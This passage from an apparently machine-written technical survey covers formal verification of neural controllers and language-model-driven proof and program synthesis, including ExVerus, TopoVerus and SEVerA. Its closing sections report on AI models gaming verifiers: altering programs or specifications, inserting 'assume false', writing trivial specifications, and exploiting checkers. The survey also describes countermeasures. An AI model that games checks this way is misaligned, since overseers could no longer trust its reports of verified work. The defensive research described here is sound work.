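To verify the tree, we only need to check each rule. The first two move the cart one unit closer to 0 without passing it, so the cart always ends between −1 and 1. But starting from 10, the tree takes nine steps to reach this range and then stops at 1, while the network takes four and continues towards 0. More rules would bring the tree's performance closer to the network's but add more cases to check.

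Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama used this approach in VIPER (2018). The tree controls the system, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree visits, and the next tree learns from those actions. States where a mistake would do more harm get more weight. VIPER produced a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of Pong and another that provably balances a pole on a cart, and both performed as well as the original networks.

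These tasks are simple enough for a small tree to be nearly ideal. Verma and colleagues, also in 2018, extracted short programs from a neural network that drove in a racing simulator. The programs drove more smoothly than the network and generalized better to new tracks, but their laps were slower.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) found a way to keep most of a neural controller's performance. They use counterexamples to synthesize a program that imitates the network, together with an invariant that proves the program safe. The network stays in control unless it proposes an action that would take the system outside the invariant, in which case the program takes over as a shield.

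Direct verification has since made extraction less necessary for small systems, such as Hyperlyve's robot arm. Larger systems still need it because SMT solvers scale poorly to deep networks, according to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026). Simplifying the certificate is also still useful. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes loops that compress the trained certificate into a smaller network before verifying it.

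### What the proof covers

A successful run proves that the conditions hold for one model $f$, with fixed weights, at every state in $D$ outside the excluded ball. The proof does not cover other models, weights or states.

Even if the conditions hold throughout $D$, a system that starts in $D$ can leave it. In the worked example, suppose the verifier had checked $V = x^2 + 5y^2$ only on the square where $x$ and $y$ lie between −3 and 3. From (2.5, 2.5), $x$ rises to 4.7, outside the square. The proof covers only $x^2 + 5y^2 < 9$, the largest sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside the square. Yarbrough and colleagues say that Hyperlyve typically certifies a much larger volume than tools that report a region of attraction, but the two volumes don't measure the same thing.

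**The excluded ball.** If the check leaves out a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin, the system may do anything inside the ball, including leave it again. The smallest level set of $x^2 + 5y^2$ that contains the ball is $x^2 + 5y^2 \le 0.05$, so the proof guarantees only that $x$ eventually stays within about 0.22 of 0. Li and colleagues avoid this by excluding a level set, which they prove the system enters and never leaves. Hyperlyve reduces the excluded distance to 0.000001, compared with about 0.0001 for FOSSIL in the same tests.

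Retraining the controller, or rounding its weights to fit a cheaper chip, requires a new proof. Even tiny rounding changes can matter. In the example, $c = 4 + 10^{-16}$ is a correct choice, but ordinary 64-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 4, for which $\dot V$ is zero wherever $x = 2y$. The verifier's arithmetic is also a risk. Hyperlyve's soundness theorem assumes exact calculation, but the tool uses floating-point numbers and skips regions too thin to measure reliably.

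Suppose the model has $k = 4$, but the real machine follows $x' = -x + ky$ with a different $k$. Then $\dot V$ is negative everywhere except at 0 exactly when $k^2 < 4c$, so the certificate with $c = 5$ holds for $k$ up to about 4.47. At $k = 5$ the machine is still stable, but this certificate no longer proves it. At $k = 10$ the safety claim itself is false, because from (1, 1) the machine reaches $x = 4.07$, past the limit of 3.

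A designer can build such errors into the requirement. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) searches for certificates that hold under every disturbance up to a state-dependent limit. It tests the method on six systems and notes that the computation needed for verification still grows rapidly with the number of variables.

The model may also leave out how the controller runs. Suppose $x' = u$ and the controller sets $u = -3x$. With $V = x^2$, the derivative of $V$ is $-6x^2$, so the system is stable if the controller reacts continuously. But if a computer updates $u$ only once a second, $x$ changes to $x - 3x = -2x$ between updates. The error doubles every second, so the machine is unstable even though the proof for the continuous model is valid. To keep it stable, the computer has to update $u$ at intervals shorter than two thirds of a second.

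## Language models as learners and as components

A language model can be the learner in formal synthesis, writing programs or proofs that a formal checker accepts or rejects. The guarantee then depends on the checker and the specification. A model can also be a component that the finished program calls while it runs, in which case the proof has to hold whatever the model returns.

### Learning from counterexamples

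The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is one example of what an untrusted proposer with a trusted checker can now do. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof in November 2026, having found it with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A single success doesn't show how reliably such a learner uses counterexamples.

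In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) measured this on *regular expressions*, patterns that describe the same sets of strings as finite automata. For example, $(a^*b)^*$ matches the empty string and every string of a's and b's that ends in b. The star means "repeated any number of times", and the two nested stars give this expression a *star depth* of 2. The model receives labelled strings and proposes an expression. A teacher that has the target runs an exact equivalence test and returns strings on which the proposal and the target differ.

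The table shows how often the model found targets over a three-letter alphabet:

| What the model gets | Star depth 1 | Star depth 3 | Star depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelled strings | 50.8% | 27.0% | 3.2% |
| Counterexamples | 92.1% | 61.9% | 23.8% |
| Counterexamples, with reflection and repair | 100% | 77.8% | 38.1% |

In *reflection*, the model reviews its earlier reasoning and explains what went wrong. In *repair*, it must revise an expression that has invalid syntax or contradicts an earlier example.

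The counterexamples in the table are *clustered*, meaning that each one covers every string that fails in the same way, rather than a single string. The pattern S[0-9]#run, for instance, stands for ten strings with the same label. At star depth 2, the full method found 18 of 21 targets with clusters and 10 with single strings. At star depth 3, it found 16 with clusters and 11 with single strings. These comparisons come from one run per target, but the differences are large.

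The choice of model matters at least as much as the feedback. The results in the table come from the open model gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, found 85.7% of the targets at star depth 4.

Angluin's L\* would learn every one of these targets exactly, after at most eight wrong conjectures, if it could also make membership queries, because no target has more than nine states. A language model is more useful where no such efficient algorithm exists.

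In *Hypothesis Frontier*, Batzoglou (2026) asks models for a single logical formula, written with "for all" and "there is", that picks out the right objects in each of several small *worlds*. Each world lists its objects, their properties and the relations between them, so a program can test a formula on every object.

Suppose P holds for objects 1, 2 and 3, Q holds only for 3, and the formula should pick out 1 and 2. The language model outputs "P(x)", which wrongly includes 3. A symbolic repair step searches for a condition that excludes 3 but keeps 1 and 2. It finds "not Q(x)", and the formula becomes "P(x) and not Q(x)". If errors remain, the system keeps the best formula so far and gives it to the model in the next round, along with the objects the formula misclassifies.

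With at most six rounds, this method beat repeating the original prompt in all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 percentage points. When Batzoglou ran the solver Z3 first and used the language model only on the problems Z3 had not solved, the success rate rose by another 2.2 to 11.5 points and the number of model calls fell by 8.3% to 46.6%.

A formula that passes is known to be correct only in the worlds tested. Models often write long formulas that treat each training world as a separate case, and Batzoglou found it harder to get them to write short rules that also hold in new worlds.

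### What such a learner lacks

The termination proof for counterexample-guided synthesis requires each new candidate to be consistent with all earlier counterexamples. A language model's candidates may not be, even when the prompt contains all the examples. Liu and colleagues' repair loop sends inconsistent expressions back to the model, but after a fixed number of attempts it passes on the best one found, even if it is still inconsistent with some examples. Without the loop, the number of successes at star depth 2 fell from 18 to 14 out of 21 targets.

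Designers usually limit the number of rounds to prevent endless repetition. They can do better by testing each candidate on the earlier counterexamples and calling the verifier only on those that pass. Each call then either succeeds or rules out a new candidate, as in the classical loop. But the language model may never produce another candidate that passes these tests.

A language model also doesn't search exhaustively, so a correct program may exist even if the model fails for ten rounds. A model with an independent 1% chance of success in each round would succeed within ten rounds only 9.6% of the time. A solver, by contrast, can prove that no program from a component library fits the examples.

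For a finite class, a designer can restore termination and exhaustive search by alternating the model's proposals with those of a program that lists every candidate. With $N$ candidates, the loop ends after at most $2N$ calls to the verifier, and if every candidate fails, this again proves that the class contains no correct program. For a large class, $2N$ calls are too many to make in practice. Batzoglou's combination with Z3 is more practical, but Z3 had a limit of 30 minutes per problem, so its failures don't prove that no correct program exists.

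### Counterexamples for broken proofs

Much current work uses language models to write proofs for existing programs. In *proof repair*, the model leaves the program and its specification unchanged and edits only the annotations the verifier needs, such as loop invariants.

Verifiers often give little information about why a proof failed. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, may report only that an invariant fails at the end of a loop. For a short program that finds the largest number in a list, Verus produced a 7,083-line formula, and the solver returned "unknown" with a 3,130-line log.

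In *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the language model instead writes a small query about the program's own variables, one that might assume that the list has length 2. The solver can then return a readable state, such as the list [−1, −1] with a current maximum of 0.

The loop from the section on learned specifications shows how such a state helps. The loop starts at $x = 0$, adds 3 while $x$ is below 6, and must not end at 7. Suppose the model proposes the invariant $x \neq 7$. The state $x = 4$ satisfies it, but one pass through the loop leads to 7. The program never reaches 4, so the invariant is true but too weak, and the model should strengthen it, for example to "$x$ is a multiple of 3". If the model instead proposes $x < 6$, the state $x = 3$ satisfies it but leads to 6. The program does reach 3, so this invariant is false and the model has to replace it.

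ExVerus confirms a counterexample to an invariant by having Verus check a copy of the loop body that starts in the counterexample's state. The language model judges whether the program can reach that state. It then writes several repairs, and ExVerus keeps the one that rules out the most confirmed counterexamples. A wrong judgment wastes an attempt, but it can't make Verus accept an invalid proof.

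With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ExVerus proved 41.2% of 68 tasks from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, compared with 29.4% when the model received only error messages. It proved eight of 28 LeetCode problems, compared with seven using error messages alone, and both methods proved 95.5% of 67 easier tasks. ExVerus often outperforms an earlier tool, AutoVerus, by a larger margin, but that comparison is less fair because AutoVerus performs worse with the current version of Verus.

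Giving ExVerus more counterexamples helped only slightly. Yang and colleagues tested it on 187 proofs that each needed a change to one invariant, with one repair attempt per proof. It repaired 106 with ten counterexamples and 100 with one.

*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) removes the solver query and trains a 32-billion-parameter model, TopoVerus, to write the counterexample itself, then an explanation and a repaired proof. The main reward depends on whether Verus accepts the proof, and the model receives no reward if it has changed the program or the specification. A further reward encourages it to state basic invariants, such as the limits on an index, before the invariants that depend on them.

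TopoVerus solved 61.6% of 471 problems in a single run of up to ten repair steps, 5.7 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Most of this lead comes from a single benchmark of 266 deliberately obfuscated programs. On the other 205 problems, TopoVerus solved about 104 and Sonnet 4.5 about 99. On 53 tasks from systems software, Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.5% and TopoVerus 30.2%.

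The counterexamples did help. Before any reinforcement learning, a version of the model trained to write them solved 50.5% of the problems, while a version trained to explain failures in ordinary prose solved 39.3%. They also helped other models. Sonnet 4.5 repaired 39.0% of 118 difficult failed proofs when given TopoVerus's counterexamples and 31.4% when given the prose explanations. Nothing checks these counterexamples, and some may describe impossible runs, so they serve only as hints.

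A language model can also act as the oracle. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to refute false mathematical statements by naming a counterexample and proving in Lean that it is one. They made about 575,000 practice problems by removing assumptions from proved theorems. For example, the theorem "every even number greater than 2 is composite" becomes false if "even" is removed, and 3 is a counterexample. Any counterexample must violate the removed assumption, so the model gets partial credit in training for proving that 3 is odd.

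On the first attempt, the trained model succeeded 47% to 74% more often than the strongest alternative. Lean can confirm the counterexamples such a model finds, so the model can answer counterexample queries, but not correctness queries.

### Scores on verified code generation

Scores on verified code depend heavily on how much of the work people have already done. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reached 97.0% on HumanEval tasks translated into Dafny and 89.1% on DafnyBench, a larger collection. In both, the program and its specification already exist, and the system only has to add annotations.

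Scores are far lower when a system starts from a problem in English and has to produce the specification, the program and the proof. Vempaty and colleagues built a pipeline around Claude Opus 4.7 that succeeded in 7.79% of 6,870 attempts at 687 LeetCode problems from the VeriContest benchmark. The best earlier result they cite is 5.51%, from GPT-5.5. The two systems had different budgets and procedures, so the gap doesn't show which model is better. Newer models may do better than both, but an attempt still fails if there is an error in the specification, the program or the proof.

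### Contracts around model calls

SEVerA's main purpose is to synthesize programs that call language models or other neural networks. It separates a specification that every output must meet from a score that measures how useful the output is. The user supplies both, along with some examples and a library of ordinary functions. SEVerA then works in four steps:

1. A *planner*, which is itself a language model, defines the model calls that the program may need. For each call it writes a contract, a prompt and a *fallback*, an ordinary function that doesn't use a model. Dafny has to prove that the fallback meets the contract.
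2. The planner combines these guarded calls with library functions into a program, as in component-based synthesis.
3. Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the specification, relying only on the contracts of its parts. If the proof fails, the planner sees which parts failed and tries again.
4. Training adjusts the parameters of the models inside the verified program to raise its score.

When the program runs, each guarded call prompts its model and checks the output against the contract. If the output fails, the next prompt includes the conditions it violated. After five failures, the call returns the fallback's output.

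An output that passes the check meets the contract, because the check evaluates the contract itself. If no output passes, the call returns the fallback's output, which Dafny has proved correct. The call's guarantee doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so training can't break it.

In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the guarded call is to a small neural network, and its contract requires a number between two limits. The fallback replaces any number outside the limits with the nearer limit. If the limits are 1 and 1.5 and the network returns 7 five times, the call returns 1.5.

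The task is to find an unknown function from noisy measurements, given that for $x \ge 0$ it satisfies

$$f(x) \ge x^{0.8} \;\text{ if } x \le 1, \qquad f(x) \ge \sqrt{x} \;\text{ if } x \ge 1.$$

The planner proposes $f(x) = a\,x^d$, with one guarded call returning $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and another returning $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8. For $x$ up to 1, lowering the exponent never lowers the power, so $x^d \ge x^{0.8}$. For $x$ of at least 1, raising the exponent never lowers the power, so $x^d \ge \sqrt{x}$. Since $a$ is at least 1, both lower bounds also hold for $f(x)$. The program is therefore correct for every $a$ and $d$ within the limits.

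Dafny rejects another candidate, $ax + b$ with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, because the proof has to cover every value that training might produce. The candidate would meet the requirement with $a = b = 1$ but not with $a = b = 0$.

Training then sets $a$ to 1.11 and $d$ to 0.503, which brings the program very close to the true function, $\sqrt{1.23x}$. The contract didn't guarantee this result. With $a = 1.5$ and $d = 0.8$, the program would still meet its specification but would return about 59.7 at $x = 100$ instead of 11.1. The specification sets no upper limit, so only the training data prevent such errors.

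The proof also relies on the contracts and axioms for the library functions, which SEVerA assumes are correct. One printed axiom, that for all real $x \le 1$ a larger exponent never gives a larger power, is false for $x = -2$, since $(-2)^2 = 4$ is larger than $(-2)^1 = -2$. The example uses the axiom only for non-negative $x$, where it holds for these exponents. But if the verifier were also given the usual facts about squares, it could derive a contradiction and then "prove" any program correct. Restricting the axiom to positive $x$ would remove this problem.

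Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on writing Dafny annotations, on simulated customer-service conversations with company policies to follow, and on turning school word problems into formulas. The table gives success rates, with the share of contract violations in parentheses. SEVerA itself had no violations:

| Task | Model alone | Search without contracts | SEVerA | SEVerA used a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
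| Annotations, HumanEval | 73.7% (8.1%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| Annotations, DafnyBench | 68.7% (10.3%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, shop | 11.3% (76.3%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 13.2% (68.4%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| Word problems | 38.3% (10.6%) | not tested | 66.0% | 2.1% |

The theorem predicts the absence of violations. The higher success rates are more surprising, since a restriction could have made the programs less useful. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the gain to the search, because contracts rule out shortcuts and push the planner towards better programs. Some of the samples are small, though. The airline test had 38 conversations, so the last two success rates correspond to 17 and 20 successes.

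They trained the underlying model only for the word problems, which raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 31 out of 47, and there were still no violations. They didn't train for the annotations because they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose parameters they couldn't change, or for the conversations because training would have cost too much.

They also prove that a model can be guarded without becoming less useful if every permitted output scores higher than every forbidden one. Their score for Dafny annotations doesn't meet this condition, because an unaltered program that fails to verify scores 0, the same as an altered one. The guarded model still can't score lower than the unguarded one, because the guard replaces only outputs that score 0.

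### When the specification is weak

The main objection to both uses of language models is that a checker accepts any output that satisfies the specification, even if it is useless or harmful. In SEVerA, the contract for the Dafny tasks requires only a valid program that matches the input except in its annotations. The fallback, returning the input unchanged, always satisfies this contract but solves just 5.1% of the HumanEval tasks. In the customer-service tests, the contract covers actions such as issuing a refund but not what the agent tells the customer, so an agent could satisfy it and still give false information.

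Searching for higher scores can make the problem worse. On DafnyBench, the verifier accepted 71.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs, including 2.4 percentage points from programs that the model had altered. When the planner searched for better agents without contracts, the verifier accepted 84.8%, including 5.6 points from altered programs. The search also produced more real solutions, but it more than doubled the share of outputs that were false solutions. The model may have made some of these changes by mistake, but all of them raise a score based only on the verifier.

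*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a subtler failure in models trained by reinforcement learning. When a task calls for a general rule, a model can instead satisfy the verifier by listing the right label for each instance. Batzoglou's long case-by-case formulas are similar, but they can arise without a reward for the shortcut.

One remedy is to keep the model from changing the task. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learns to write Dafny programs from the verifier's feedback. On a sorting task, it could cheat by adding a precondition that the list is empty, or by replacing the postcondition "the list is sorted" with "true". It could also add the statement "assume false", from which Dafny can prove anything. The reward is therefore 0 if the model uses any of these tricks. For a program without them, the reward is 0.1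 if it compiles but doesn't verify, and 1 if it verifies.

This protects an existing specification, but not one the model writes itself. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications and gives no reward for trivial ones such as "true". Without this rule, a trivial specification that verifies could score higher than a substantive one that doesn't, and the model might learn to write only trivial ones.

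Vempaty and colleagues use a structural test that requires at least one postcondition to mention something defined in a separate specification file. In an early audit of their own pipeline, about 27% of the components that Dafny had verified failed this test. The test takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it checks only names, so it rejects a meaningful condition written directly into the program and accepts a condition from the specification file that is always true.

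On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs that met this requirement still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause. Executable tests of the postcondition, like those used on specifications written by language models, are a stronger check.

The checker can also have flaws. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), one model looks for ways to earn the reward without completing the task, and another patches the checker against each exploit. The attacking model is weaker than the agents the checker will later judge, so it can read the checker's code to compensate. On three benchmarks for AI agents, the patched checkers reduced how often stronger models cheated successfully.

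This is a counterexample-guided loop, with the checker as the candidate and each exploit as a counterexample. The attacking model can find flaws but cannot prove that none remain, so the final checker may still have some. A patch can also make the checker reject legitimate solutions, so the loop needs positive examples, which are known good solutions that every new version of the checker must accept.
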